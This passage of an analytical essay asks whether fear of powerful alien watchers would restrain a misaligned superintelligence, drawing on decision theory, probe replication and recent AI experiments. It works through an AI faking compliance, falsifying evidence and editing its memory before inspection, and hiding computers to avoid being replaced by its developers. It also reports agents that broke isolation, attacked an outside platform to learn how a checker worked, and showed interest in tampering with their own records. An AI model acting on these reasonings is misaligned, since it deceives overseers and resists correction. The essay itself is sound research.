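Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), an essay on how humans might govern their own space colonies, explains why punishment works badly over cosmic distances. If one colony conquered a galaxy, its neighbours might need millions of years to learn of it and prepare a response. Each would also prefer to strengthen its own defences and leave the fighting to others. Forethought concludes that enforcement has to be local and prevent crimes before they happen. It proposes that every probe carry a superintelligent guard, which would stay more powerful than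 anyone else in the new colony and let no probe leave without a copy of itself.

Older civilizations may have reached the same conclusion. If so, their territories would be full of guards, and a selfish AI would behave well there. Elsewhere, it would behave well only as far as it feared guards it had not found.

Watchers who can see an AI's machines may still not know what the machines are doing. Forethought imagines a trade between Earl on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy. Earl devotes some resources to hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible, and in return Andy runs copies of Earl on computers. From space, a computer running hedonium probably looks much like a computer running Earl. If Andy cheats, Earl may keep the bargain for two million years before finding out.

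An AI could fake obedience to a rule. Suppose that obeying honestly would reduce what it could achieve by 1 per cent, while a convincing fake would reduce it by 0.1 per cent. Suppose also that there is a 2.6 per cent chance that punishing watchers exist, and that they would see through the fake one time in ten. Faking then adds a 0.26 per cent chance of destruction, which brings the total expected loss to about 0.36 per cent, so the AI cheats. If the watchers would see through the fake half the time, the expected loss from faking is about 1.4 per cent, and the AI would lose less by obeying honestly.

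Compliance with some rules would be particularly easy to fake. An AI that had to treat its makers well could keep a few of them drugged and smiling for visitors, or kill them all and fabricate evidence that they were thriving. Watchers who expected this would ignore such evidence, so the AI would gain nothing by actually obeying the rule.

An AI might still stay honest where nobody was watching if it expected a later audit. Bostrom points out that actors outside the host's control may come within it later, for example when they meet a more advanced civilization. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have suggested that AIs could inspect each other's minds, make themselves visibly trustworthy, or jointly build a third AI to represent them both. A much older power could demand to see a newcomer's records. The newcomer also couldn't erase all the evidence, because light from a planet it had torn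 apart would keep travelling outward.

An AI could edit its own memory before an inspection, and might have millions of years to do so before meeting anyone. It might also refuse to be inspected, since opening its mind would show a possible enemy its abilities and weaknesses. But an older civilization would probably be better at detecting false memories than the AI was at creating them, and could treat a refusal as a sign of guilt. The threat of inspection is therefore a fairly strong deterrent for an AI that expects to meet a more powerful civilization. An AI that thinks such a meeting very unlikely would still keep only rules that required little sacrifice.

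### Motives and lost uncertainty

Obeying every rule might not be enough. Bostrom suggests that the cosmic host may judge how a newcomer reached its decision as well as the decision. Approaching the host with a hard maximizing attitude might be wrong in itself, and "game theory may be morally suspect".

This is a problem for the restraint reply, which relies on game theory throughout. An AI that spared its neighbours because it had calculated what it would lose in a war would be behaving correctly, but for a reason the host might despise. Simulators could presumably see that calculation, even though distant aliens could not. The AI would then have a selfish reason to acquire better motives, but the simulators could see that reason too.

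The AI may also lose its self-interested reason to keep a rule once it learns more. Bostrom compares this to the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose rules for their society before they know their place in it. Even selfish people may choose fair rules, because any of them could turn out to be the weakest.

A new superintelligence is in a similar position while it does not know whether it is stronger or weaker than its neighbours. If it has resource-satiable goals, it would welcome a rule that the strong must spare the weak, because it would give up almost nothing if it proved to be strong and the rule would save nearly everything for it if it proved to be weak. But once it discovers that it is the strongest power in reach, it no longer needs the rule's protection and might break it for even a small gain.

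### Watchers who can only predict the AI

Bostrom also describes how members of the cosmic host too far away to see or reach the AI might still influence it. They could control something in their own region that the AI cares about, and decide what to do with it based on how they expect the AI to behave. For example, a distant civilization might fill a galaxy with paperclips if it predicted that a paperclip maximizer would spare weaker neighbours.

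The AI's choice resembles Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle about decisions. You can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected you to take only that one, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Three theories of rational choice treat the problem differently.

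- Causal decision theory considers only what your choice can bring about. The money is already in the closed box or it isn't, so you take both boxes.
- Evidential decision theory recommends the choice that would be the best news. Taking only the closed box is strong evidence that it contains a million dollars, so you leave the thousand.
- Functional decision theory treats your choice as the result of a procedure that the predictor has also modelled. People whose procedure leaves the thousand find the million, so you leave it.

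An AI that followed causal decision theory would ignore watchers who could only predict it, because nothing it did could affect them. It would keep rules only for watchers who could respond to its actions.

An AI that follows evidential decision theory would spare its neighbours if doing so was strong enough evidence that the distant paperclips existed. But this reasoning could also lead it to break rules. If it believed that ruthless AIs usually survive, it might destroy its makers because doing so would be evidence that it was ruthless and therefore likely to survive.

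An AI that follows functional decision theory would keep the rule if a rule-keeping procedure did better overall, counting all the places where somebody had modelled that procedure. Updateless decision theory, a related view, also deals with the problem of lost uncertainty. It recommends the policy that looked best before the agent learned its own situation, so an updateless AI could go on sparing the weak after discovering that it was the strongest.

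Nobody knows which decision theory a superintelligence would follow. When researchers asked two leading language models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which theory was correct, each chose functional decision theory all 100 times.

The same researchers found that training can push a model the other way. They had copies of the language model Kimi K2.6 play a game in which each copy could give up one point so that another copy gained two. They rewarded each answer for scoring above the average of its group. Only selfish answers could do so, and Kimi learned to be selfish. Afterwards it was 3.4 times as likely to say that causal decision theory was correct, although nobody had trained it on that question. The game was deliberately artificial, and ordinary training may have a much weaker effect. Still, an AI that had learned by competing with others might care only about watchers who could reach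 it.

### Cooperation between AIs that never meet

Evidential and functional decision theory may give an AI reason to cooperate even if nobody tries to predict it, an idea known as evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (Chi and Aldred, 2024) explains that, on these theories, your decisions in a sense influence what similar agents do, even if those agents never observe you. A large enough universe would contain many AIs that reason much as ours does. If ours takes their goals into account, that is evidence that they take its goals into account too. Faking cooperation would be useless, because the AI's actual choice is the evidence. *Report on modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* describes the benefit of cooperating as gains from trade between agents with different values who can have no physical contact.

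Suppose that keeping a rule costs our AI one unit of value, and that it gains two units if a similar AI elsewhere keeps the same rule. Let *ρ* be how much more likely the other AI is to keep the rule if ours does. Keeping it is then worth

2*ρ* − 1,

which is positive only if *ρ* is above one half. For an exact copy *ρ* is 1. A causal reasoner would put it at zero, because neither AI can affect the other. Weak resemblance to a great many AIs might add up to as much as strong resemblance to one.

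Accepting one of these theories would bind a misaligned AI only if it also cared about places it can never reach. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* starts from this condition. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible anywhere in the universe meets it, but one that wants only a high reward for itself does not. Bostrom notes that two reward-seeking AIs of this kind would have different goals, even though both could describe their goal as "I want high reward", because each is referring to itself.

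Cooperation must also leave both sides better off, which happens only if each can do something for the other using fewer resources than the other would need to do it for itself. Suppose a paperclip maximizer and a distant staple maximizer each use one star system to make the other's product. If both are equally good at making either, the universe has as many paperclips and staples as before, and neither AI is better off.

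In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) doubts that ECL gives humans or early AIs any practical guidance, and thinks it probably gives advanced superintelligences none either. DiGiovanni also suggests that an agent's decisions may correlate much more closely with those of agents who share its values. If so, a paperclip maximizer's choices would mostly be evidence about other paperclip maximizers, who already want the same thing.

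An AI would also need to know what the others wanted. *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* predicts that later actors will know far more than we do about what other values exist. That would help an AI cooperate, but it would not ensure a good result for people, because the AI would be seeking a compromise with minds that reason as it does, and many of them might be misaligned too. In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden thinks it could be valuable to give AIs certain desirable inclinations in case alignment fails, partly for the sake of cooperation with distant misaligned AIs, but does not think this makes alignment work much less valuable.

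### How language models respond to cosmic norms

*ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, the sequel to the critical essay on the cosmic host, tests whether language models can be persuaded to put cosmic norms ahead of human interests. Each model received a constitution, a written statement of principles, as part of its instructions. To produce the constitutions, language models playing six delegates proposed amendments to a list of 37 clauses modelled on principles that the AI company Anthropic had published. Five of the delegates represented schools of ethics, and the sixth represented the cosmic host. The amendments were then combined into two constitutions, one giving the host a 10 per cent chance of existing and the other 90 per cent.

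The models then responded to 30 dilemmas based on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths. In each, they chose between human welfare, reducing suffering and cosmic norms. The project's website, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, lists the main models as Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Flash, GPT-5.1 and 5.4, Qwen 3, Kimi K2 and OLMo 3.1.

Without a constitution, Gemini 3 Pro chose cosmic norms 18 per cent of the time, the Claude Opus models 3 to 7 per cent and the GPT models 0 to 11 per cent. With the 90 per cent constitution, Gemini chose them 35 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 chose human welfare 18 percentage points less often, but it mostly chose reducing suffering instead, and its figure for cosmic norms rose by only 4 points. Claude Opus 4.6 hardly changed, and GPT-5.1 chose cosmic norms less often.

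Another constitution left out aliens and simulations and kept only the reasoning about policies that similar agents might share. It moved Gemini 3 Pro 25 points towards cosmic norms, compared with 17 for the 90 per cent constitution. This suggests that Gemini was responding to the decision theory and not just to talk of aliens. However, this version also dropped a clause that gave absolute priority to preventing severe suffering, which could explain part of the difference.

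Most of the models kept returning to human concerns, and nearly all of them usually ranked cosmic norms last. In a long conversation between two copies of Claude Opus 4.1, the copy told to be more sympathetic to Bostrom's idea gave in to its critic after about 24 turns. Even Gemini defended its boldest proposals by saying they would help our own civilization survive. The conversations did tend to favour restraint in space, including not broadcasting and not expanding aggressively.

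The evidence is thin even for these models. Most results come from three runs, and the language models that wrote the dilemmas based them on kinds of fiction that probably appear in their training data. It is also unclear how carefully the models read their instructions. In one discussion, Gemini insisted that the 10 per cent constitution said 90 per cent and accused the other models of "hallucinating a more comfortable document". Google retired Gemini 3 Pro in March 2026, and the 90 per cent constitution moved its successor by only 12 points.

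The tests provide almost no evidence about what a misaligned superintelligence would do. Developers train language models to care about people, but that training would have failed in a misaligned superintelligence. The models also had nothing at stake, since no answer would lose them resources and nobody threatened to destroy them. Their preference for restraint only weakly supports the restraint reply, because they may have been repeating arguments that humans had published.

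## How a capable AI could still expand recklessly

A superintelligence could expand recklessly if it acted before it had thought enough, lost control of its copies, or had a goal that left no room for caution. This counts against the claim in the restraint reply that crude expansion, though dangerous, is a mistake only weaker systems would make. Even if the superintelligence made no mistakes itself, another AI from Earth might. An AI that expands deliberately because its goals require a lot of resources is a separate case, since it has considered the danger and accepted it.

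### Acting too early

Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, describes three ways self-replicating probes might get out of hand. A hostile civilization might release them on purpose. A civilization slightly more advanced than ours might recklessly add self-replication to ordinary spacecraft. Or a mature civilization might build brilliant machines for peaceful exploration and still lose control of them. Wiley thinks that people who fear such probes imagine the reckless civilization, while people who dismiss the fear imagine the mature one.

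The restraint reply also depends on the AI being mature, but an AI may be able to launch probes long before it matures, without having formed any opinion about aliens. Ivliev guesses that humans are 50 to 200 years from having AI-run industry in space that can maintain and extend itself. The probes would not need to copy themselves perfectly, because partial copying, local repair and salvaged parts would be enough.

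Trial and error also teaches engineering better than it teaches judgement about rare dangers. A badly designed engine fails on the test stand, and its designer learns from the failure. An AI can't learn about retaliation this way, because nearby watchers could destroy it after its first serious mistake, and distant ones could take thousands of years to respond. Developers can reward an AI for designing engines that work, but not for correctly judging whether anyone is watching, because they don't know the answer.

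Today's systems already show a gap between capability and judgement. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, reports that current agents can complete some tasks that would take humans weeks (METR, 2026). But METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents often showed poor judgement when helping to analyse a large hacking incident. One overlooked much of the data, and another invented differences between two sets of records. METR thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors.

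The gap may well close as AI improves. It could last longest for dangers like retaliation, where nobody can check the answers. An early AI would probably have heard of watchers, but it might not take them seriously enough. In the earlier examples, the AI with resource-satiable goals held back if the chance of destruction was above 1 per cent. The chance that punishing watchers existed was 2.6 per cent. If the AI underestimated that chance by a factor of three, it would put it at about 0.9 per cent and launch.

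Pressure could have the same effect as poor judgement. Suppose the same AI sees an even chance that its developers will soon replace it with a system that has different goals, and believes it could prevent this by expanding. It would then accept up to about a 50 per cent chance of being destroyed. A long search for watchers would also be too risky, because with a 10 per cent chance of replacement each year, the AI would have only a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten years.

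An AI that feared replacement would still have safer options than expanding openly. A few hidden computers on Earth or in the asteroid belt might protect it from its developers, and nobody would see them from another star. Fear of replacement is therefore a much better reason for an AI to escape than to settle the galaxy. It would lead to open expansion mainly if the AI thought its developers, or a rival, could find it anywhere in the solar system.

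Competition with distant civilizations is a poor reason to hurry. In Olson's model, the first civilization to reach a galaxy keeps it. Suppose a civilization sees a rival starting to expand three billion light-years away and immediately sets out too, with both travelling at 90 per cent of the speed of light. By Olson's formulas, it would get only about 6 per cent of the volume it could have taken alone. But the rival's lead is already billions of years, so spending a thousand years thinking first would make almost no difference, whereas a rival on Earth might get ahead in months.

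### Copies that stop obeying

An AI that sends out even a few self-replicating probes depends on all their descendants to stay restrained. As Wiley recounts, Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that a wise civilization would never build such probes, because a mutation might lead the probes to destroy their makers' home planet or to ignore every limit on their reproduction. The probes would then spread until they had converted all the matter in the galaxy into more probes. Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* adds that, on this view, they would endanger every species they met. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) reports an argument that probes which never stopped copying themselves would consume the galaxy within 150 generations and then cannibalise each other.

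Frank Tipler, whom Sagan and Newman were answering, had already accepted in 1980 that mutation was a danger. He replied that engineers, unlike evolution, have foresight and could design the probes so that faulty copies would not reproduce. Wiley suggests that a simple checksum might be enough. A checksum is a number calculated from a program, and it changes if the program does, so a new probe could compare its checksum with the original's before starting up. Computers already refresh billions of bits of memory thousands of times a second with almost no uncorrected errors.

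Wiley also compares the probes with cells. Exploring the galaxy would take about 100 billion replications, roughly one for each star. A human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer. By this reasoning, a galaxy of probes should have about a hundred-thousandth of one person's cancer risk, even if engineers did nothing to reduce it.

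This comparison is too optimistic for two reasons. First, Wiley counts only the copies needed to explore the galaxy once. If each probe lasted a million years and the network lasted ten billion, the total number of replications would be about 10,000 times as high, which is a tenth of the number of cell divisions in a human lifetime. Second, the body destroys many abnormal cells while they are surrounded by healthy ones, whereas a faulty probe might be several light-years from the nearest working one.

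A damaged probe would not necessarily be dangerous. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016) points out that even with perfect software, small inaccuracies in cutting, welding and assembly would affect each generation. Such a probe would probably reach its star and then fail to reproduce. Software errors are more worrying. Science Frontiers describes 1982 letters to *Physics Today* suggesting that radiation in space could alter a probe's memory and drastically change its behaviour and objectives. Most such changes would probably also disable the probe, but a few might remove a limit and leave everything else working.

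Some mutant probes might eat others, but this probably wouldn't solve the problem. *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (2019) models a group of probes that mutate into predators. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) suggests that this could happen if a probe's search for materials is linked to its ability to recognise its own kind, because one mutation might then affect both. Wiley argues that predators could not catch probes that were always moving outward at full speed, because predators too would have to stop to reproduce. Standard predator-prey models also predict that the two populations rise and fall in cycles, without the prey dying out.

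The number of copies makes even a very low failure rate dangerous. Ivliev's network of quiet probes would have between a million and a billion sites. If each copy had a one-in-a-million chance of losing its restraint, a billion copies would include about 1,000 failures. With a million copies, the chance of at least one failure would be 63 per cent. To keep the chance of any failure among a billion copies below 1 per cent, each copy's chance of failing would have to be below about one in 100 billion.

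One probe that failed to hold back could be enough to start a reckless expansion. If it and its descendants doubled in number every generation, they would outnumber a billion obedient probes after 30 generations.

Ivliev replies to Sagan and Newman that an AI would recognise uncontrolled replication as a major risk and keep the process slow, limited and open to inspection. If inspections caught 999 of every 1,000 failures, the billion copies would have about one undetected failure. A second, equally good layer of inspection would reduce the expected number to 0.001, but only if the two layers fail independently. If the inspectors were copies with the same design, one flaw could make them all miss the same failures.

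Ivliev also wants the makers to be able to shut down any probe. For a probe 100 light-years away, news of a fault would take a century to arrive, and the order to stop would take another century to reach the probe. A faulty probe might also ignore the order.

A limit built into each probe would act faster. *The prospect of von neumann probes* (2022), an editorial, describes a design by the space engineer Alex Ellery that copies the way human cells count their divisions. Once a line of probes had replicated a fixed number of times, their computer memory would degrade and they could no longer reproduce. A probe that lost its restraint but kept the counter would therefore leave only a limited number of generations. The editorial notes that some cancers evade the limit in cells, and says that probes would need several more layers of protection, which nobody has yet explored.

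The simplest protection is to send probes that can't copy themselves. With the same one-in-a-million failure rate, there would be a 1 per cent chance of a failure among the ten thousand probes needed to reach every target system within 100 light-years, and a faulty probe would have no descendants. A cautious AI that wanted only a few backups would therefore have little reason to take the risk that worried Sagan and Newman, but an AI that wanted the whole galaxy would find this method very slow.

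None of these safeguards prevents an uncorrupted probe from changing its mind. A checksum protects the program, but the program holds back out of fear because of the evidence it has, and a distant copy will have different evidence. If a long search of its own region found nobody, the copy might begin to expand openly, even though its program still matched the original.

Wiley hopes that very intelligent probes would notice when one of their offspring was harmfully abnormal, and argues that if the cancer scenario seems absurd for a group of brilliant and wise humans exploring the galaxy, it should seem absurd for probes too. But wise people who live far apart for long enough come to disagree, and the restraint reply works only if they all agree on one thing indefinitely. An AI could make its copies unable to reconsider the rule, but it would then have to trust its first judgement of the danger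 forever.

### One reckless AI among many

Watchers who saw probes spreading from the Sun might not know which machine had sent them, or care. An AI that had decided to stay at home could therefore suffer for what another AI from Earth did. Suppose there are 20 independent AIs able to launch self-replicating probes, and each has a 5 per cent chance of being reckless enough to do it. The chance that at least one is reckless is

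1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.64.

The total depends on both the number of AIs and how careful each one is.

| Number of AIs | Each 1 per cent likely to be reckless | Each 5 per cent likely to be reckless |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 5 | 5 per cent | 23 per cent |
| 20 | 18 per cent | 64 per cent |
| 100 | 63 per cent | 99 per cent |

Even a capable AI could expand recklessly. If 20 AIs each estimate the chance of retaliation and their estimates differ, the one with the lowest estimate is the most likely to launch. A less capable AI that followed orders would be just as dangerous if its owner was reckless.

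Independence is a strong assumption, because developers often train AIs in similar ways on similar data. If all 20 AIs shared the same flaws, they would all be reckless or all be careful, and the chance of any launch would be 5 per cent. The true figure would probably lie between 5 and 64 per cent. Similarity helps here because a single launch may do as much damage as 20, though it is usually a weakness in safety, since one flaw can affect every system at once.

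If a single dominant AI could stop everyone else from launching, the chance of a reckless launch would fall, on the same figures, from 64 per cent to the dominant AI's own 5 per cent. It would also have no rivals to race against, which would remove much of the pressure to act early. If it stopped only nine in ten of the other 19 AIs' reckless launches, the overall chance would be about 14 per cent. Stopping the others could be hard, because small probes take little energy to launch.

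Dominance would be dangerous because nobody could correct the AI if it was wrong about watchers. The competition for dominance might also be the most reckless stage, since an AI could rush to seize resources in space before its rivals did. If the dominant AI is misaligned, humans have probably already lost control of the planet, even though the risk from watchers has fallen. A binding agreement among several AIs, or among governments, could also control launches without giving one AI all the power. But every party would have to keep the agreement, including any that appeared later. If one new AI arrived each year with a 5 per cent chance of being reckless, the chance of at least one reckless AI would pass 50 per cent after 14 years.

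### Goals that leave no room for caution

Even a highly capable AI with no rivals could expand recklessly if its designers gave it the wrong goal, because it would pursue only what it was built to maximize. Olson thinks accidents that start this way could be visible at enormous distances.

Some of these accidents would involve goals that require a lot of resources, which can make expansion worthwhile despite the risk. Others would remove the AI's reason to consider the risk at all. For example, an AI might care only about how many probes it launches in the next eight years. The nearest star beyond the Sun is just over four light-years away, so no response from there could reach Earth within eight years of the first launch. The AI could understand that watchers might destroy Earth later and still have no reason to stop. An AI that wanted only to carry out one order to settle the galaxy, whatever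 the consequences, would be equally hard to deter.

Greater intelligence would not correct such a goal. It would help the AI predict retaliation more accurately, but it would not make the AI care about retaliation. The restraint reply therefore applies only to an AI that cares about retaliation, and not, as its supporters sometimes put it, to an AI "whatever its goals". An AI built not to model distant minds might care about retaliation but fail to predict it.

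If accidents of this kind were common, astronomers might have seen one. Ivliev cites the G-HAT survey, which used infrared data from the WISE space telescope to look for galaxies where technology was turning much of the starlight into waste heat. The survey found no obvious case. This is some evidence that large accidents are rare, but its strength depends on how many civilizations have had the chance to cause one.

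Suppose there are two equally likely hypotheses. On the first, half of all civilizations that build a superintelligence have a visible accident, and on the second, only one in 1,000 does. If ten civilizations within view had built one, the probability of seeing no accidents would be about 0.1 per cent on the first hypothesis and 99 per cent on the second, so seeing none would almost rule out the first. But suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that no civilization within view has built a superintelligence, and a 10 per cent chance that ten have. The probability of seeing no accidents is then about 90 per cent on the first hypothesis and 99.9 per cent on the second, so seeing none lowers the probability that accidents are common only from 50 to about 47 per cent.

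The true shift could be even smaller, because machines that spread at almost the speed of light would be hard to see before they arrived. The silence also doesn't show whether superintelligences are careful or whether somebody destroys the careless ones early.

### Evidence from today's AI agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking tasks, some of which were impossible to complete as instructed. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had worked out how to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, an outside platform for sharing AI models. They recognised that the attack went beyond their assigned tasks, but joined in because they thought it would help the group.

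A mistaken belief about being watched drove much of this behaviour. The agents had already worked out the answers they needed, but they thought an automated checker would read the records of their actions and fail them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the checker worked. OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting their answers.

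The agents expected somebody to examine their conduct and tried to deceive the examiner, which is a problem for the restraint reply. At least a fifth of the agents whose records METR studied showed a clear interest in tampering with those records. Coordinating with each other did not reliably make the agents careful either. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did.

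An AI facing destruction might behave very differently from these agents, which risked only a failing grade on tasks that rewarded hacking. A superintelligence could also have far better judgement. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of one research model, so the incident is weak evidence about AIs in general. The investigation was also limited to six days at OpenAI, where three researchers studied about 1,300 records and relied heavily on AI agents to read them.

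Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied a less obvious kind of recklessness, in which each member of a group does its own job and nobody checks the whole. They compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. They tested five versions of Anthropic's Claude, running each about 30 times in each arrangement.

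In one task, the agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases while keeping the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The agents could not meet both goals at once, so they had to choose between safety and cost. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model's team scored only 3 points lower on safety than the single agent.

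Much of the difference on the sepsis task came from diffusion of responsibility. Teams tested the finished system less often, found fewer dangers and were less likely to fix those they found. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap, although the link was weaker on the news task. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The best remedy was a written safety specification combined with one agent responsible for the whole system's safety.

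A superintelligence that divided its work among many copies could have the same problem. One copy might design engines, another might mine asteroids and a third might choose targets, but none might be responsible for asking who could be watching. The experiment can't show how likely this is, because it tested one company's models on artificial tasks, and a superintelligence might coordinate its copies much better. It could also use the same remedy, making one copy responsible for considering who might be watching and giving it the authority to stop a launch.

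## How much retaliation risk is left to misalignment

An aligned superintelligence could make most of the same mistakes as a misaligned one. Its copies could drift from their instructions, a rival could launch first, and the people it worked for could be in a hurry. If an aligned AI would provoke more powerful civilizations nearly as often as a misaligned one, misalignment might add little to the risk of retaliation, even if that risk is high.

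### A formula for the difference

Suppose punishing watchers exist with probability *w*. They punish an AI that expands openly with probability *d*<sub>open</sub>, and any other AI with probability *d*<sub>other</sub>, which is above zero because they might find hidden probes or attack every superintelligence they discover. If a misaligned AI expands openly with probability *m*, the chance that watchers punish it is

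*w* × [*m* × *d*<sub>open</sub> + (1 − *m*) × *d*<sub>other</sub>].

For an aligned AI, *a* takes the place of *m*. Subtracting the aligned AI's risk from the misaligned AI's, and multiplying by the loss *L* that a punishment would cause, gives the extra cost of misalignment:

extra cost = *w* × (*d*<sub>open</sub> − *d*<sub>other</sub>) × (*m* − *a*) × *L*.

The table uses the 2.6 per cent chance of punishing watchers from the earlier worked example, with *d*<sub>open</sub> at 90 per cent and *d*<sub>other</sub> at 10 per cent. All three numbers are invented.

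| *m* | *a* | Risk with a misaligned AI | Risk with an aligned AI | Added by misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 0 per cent | 2.3 per cent | 0.3 per cent | 2.1 points |
| 50 per cent | 30 per cent | 1.3 per cent | 0.9 per cent | 0.4 points |
| 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 1.3 per cent | 1.3 per cent | 0 |
| 30 per cent | 50 per cent | 0.9 per cent | 1.3 per cent | −0.4 points |

If misaligned AIs always expand openly and aligned ones never do, misalignment adds about 2.1 percentage points to the risk of retaliation. If the chance of open expansion is 50 per cent for a misaligned AI (*m*) and 30 per cent for an aligned one (*a*), misalignment adds only about 0.4 points. It adds nothing if *m* equals *a*, and if *a* is higher than *m*, solving alignment makes retaliation more likely.

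More dangerous watchers would widen the gap in risk between aligned and misaligned AI without changing which is safer. If *w* were ten times as high, misalignment would add 4.2 points in the second row of the table, but alignment would add 4.2 points in the last row. Evidence about aliens therefore can't show that fear of them is a reason to align AI, because that depends on how the two kinds of AI would behave.

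The middle figures could arise as follows. If 60 per cent of misaligned superintelligences have resource-hungry goals, and 80 per cent of those expand openly but only 5 per cent of the others do, then *m* is 50 per cent. If people with an aligned AI have a 75 per cent chance of wanting to settle other stars, and the AI would then do it openly 40 per cent of the time, then *a* is 30 per cent.

The formula also assumes both AIs face the same risk for the same behaviour, which may overstate the aligned AI's risk. Suppose both expand openly half the time, but watchers punish the aligned AI's expansion only 50 per cent of the time because it leaves inhabited systems alone. Misalignment then adds about 0.5 points even though *m* equals *a*. But a misaligned AI would probably leave those systems alone too, since it would give up very little by doing so.

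### Would an aligned AI expand less?

The best reason to expect a gap is that an aligned AI would care what happened to Earth. It would presumably warn the people it worked for that they were the easiest target.

Bostrom's observation that human values look resource-satiable gives weaker support. People content with one galaxy might still openly settle a hundred billion stars, which would alarm any watchers among those stars. Satiable values would greatly reduce *a* only if people were content with much less than a galaxy.

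An aligned AI has the goals its makers intended, and its makers may intend to settle the stars. When Elon Musk announced the merger of the rocket company SpaceX with the AI company xAI, he described a mission to "extend the light of consciousness to the stars" (Fortune, 2026). An AI that served owners with this ambition would have to talk them out of it or carry it out.

AI 2027, a detailed forecast written as a story, includes both a misaligned and an aligned superintelligence. The Chinese AI secretly admits to its American counterpart that it is misaligned and wants to accumulate power and computing resources forever, gradually colonising the stars to get them. The American AI replies that its own alignment training succeeded and that it will one day help its masters fill the universe with utopian colonies. They divide space between them, and the aligned AI takes the larger share because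 its side is stronger. In this story *m* and *a* are both 100 per cent, so misalignment adds nothing to the risk of retaliation.

Nobody in the negotiation worries that a more powerful civilization might be watching. The narrator explains why in the story's other ending, where a misaligned AI wins, citing "compelling theoretical reasons" to expect no aliens within about fifty million light years. A story is weak evidence about what superintelligences would do, but this one shows that people who think carefully about AI can picture a successful outcome in which humans expand as widely as a misaligned AI would.

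An aligned AI might also be less free to hold back. A misaligned AI that judged open expansion too dangerous could stay at home, whereas one trained to follow instructions might warn its owners of the danger and then expand anyway when they told it to. An AI that cared about people's welfare more than their orders could refuse, but many developers would be reluctant to build a superintelligence that can overrule them.

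*m* is probably somewhat larger than *a*, because aligned AIs have a motive for caution that misaligned ones lack, and some misaligned ones will want a lot of resources. A gap near 100 points is hard to believe, because it would require nearly every misaligned AI to ignore the watchers or accept the risk, and nearly every group of humans able to settle the galaxy to choose not to.

### Whether the cosmic host would want alignment solved

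Bostrom finds it unclear whether aligned AIs would be more agreeable neighbours to the host than misaligned ones. He suggests that the host may care less about what a new AI wants than about how cooperative it is. This might depend partly on the AI's decision theory and partly on how easily resources satisfy it.

If alignment failures tend to produce resource-hungry AIs, the host might prefer that humans solve alignment. But Bostrom says that, for all anyone knows, nearly all alignment failures might go wrong in the same direction, even in different civilizations. If they do, and the host consists mostly of AIs that began as alignment failures, its members might welcome another AI that shared their goal, however resource-hungry. A galaxy of paperclip maximizers, for example, would have little reason to stop a newcomer from making paperclips, and more reason to object to humans who wanted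 the metal for something else. If failures instead produce several competing resource-hungry goals, a new misaligned AI would probably be a rival, and the host might again prefer alignment.

The formula can show how much it would matter if the watchers shared the misaligned AI's goal. Suppose *m* is 50 per cent, *a* is 30 per cent, and watchers with that goal would punish the AI's open expansion only 10 per cent of the time, no more often than they would punish it for staying at home. The risk is then about 0.3 per cent with a misaligned AI and 0.9 per cent with an aligned one. If there were a 40 per cent chance that the watchers shared the goal, the two kinds of AI would be equally risky on average.

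A 40 per cent chance seems high. Different civilizations would train their machines on different tasks, and even companies on Earth use different methods. The goal would also have to concern the world at large, not just the AI's own reward. Still, the possibility narrows the gap.

The host prefers alignment, but Bostrom thinks it may also want superintelligence to exist here, since a cooperative one could be a useful trading partner. The host would then dislike delays that made it much more likely that humans never build one. In his view, a six-month worldwide ban would be more of a concern than a six-month pause by one leading developer to check its safety mechanisms, because support for a ban and the institutions enforcing it could both grow.

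None of this is much evidence about retaliation, because the host might prefer one outcome without being willing or able to punish the other. The watchers most likely to strike are those that fear newcomers, and they would presumably prefer that humans never build a superintelligence at all.

### Who is left to be harmed

So far *L* has been the same for both kinds of AI. But *L* for humans may differ between the two, because a misaligned AI could kill everyone long before any watchers responded, and retaliation would then do humans no further harm. In the ending of AI 2027 where the misaligned AI wins, humans survive only as genomes and brain scans in a memory bank. A strike on the solar system would destroy these last records, but the people would already be dead.

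This is fairly likely because distant civilizations watching Earth would take thousands of years to respond, while the AI could need Earth's material within decades.

Suppose humans have a 30 per cent chance of surviving a misaligned AI. With *m* at 50 per cent, there is a 1.3 per cent chance that watchers punish the AI, so the chance that humans survive the AI and then die in retaliation is about 0.4 per cent. An aligned AI leaves everyone alive, so with *a* at 30 per cent, the chance that humans die in retaliation is about 0.9 per cent. The misaligned AI now looks safer if we count only human deaths from retaliation.

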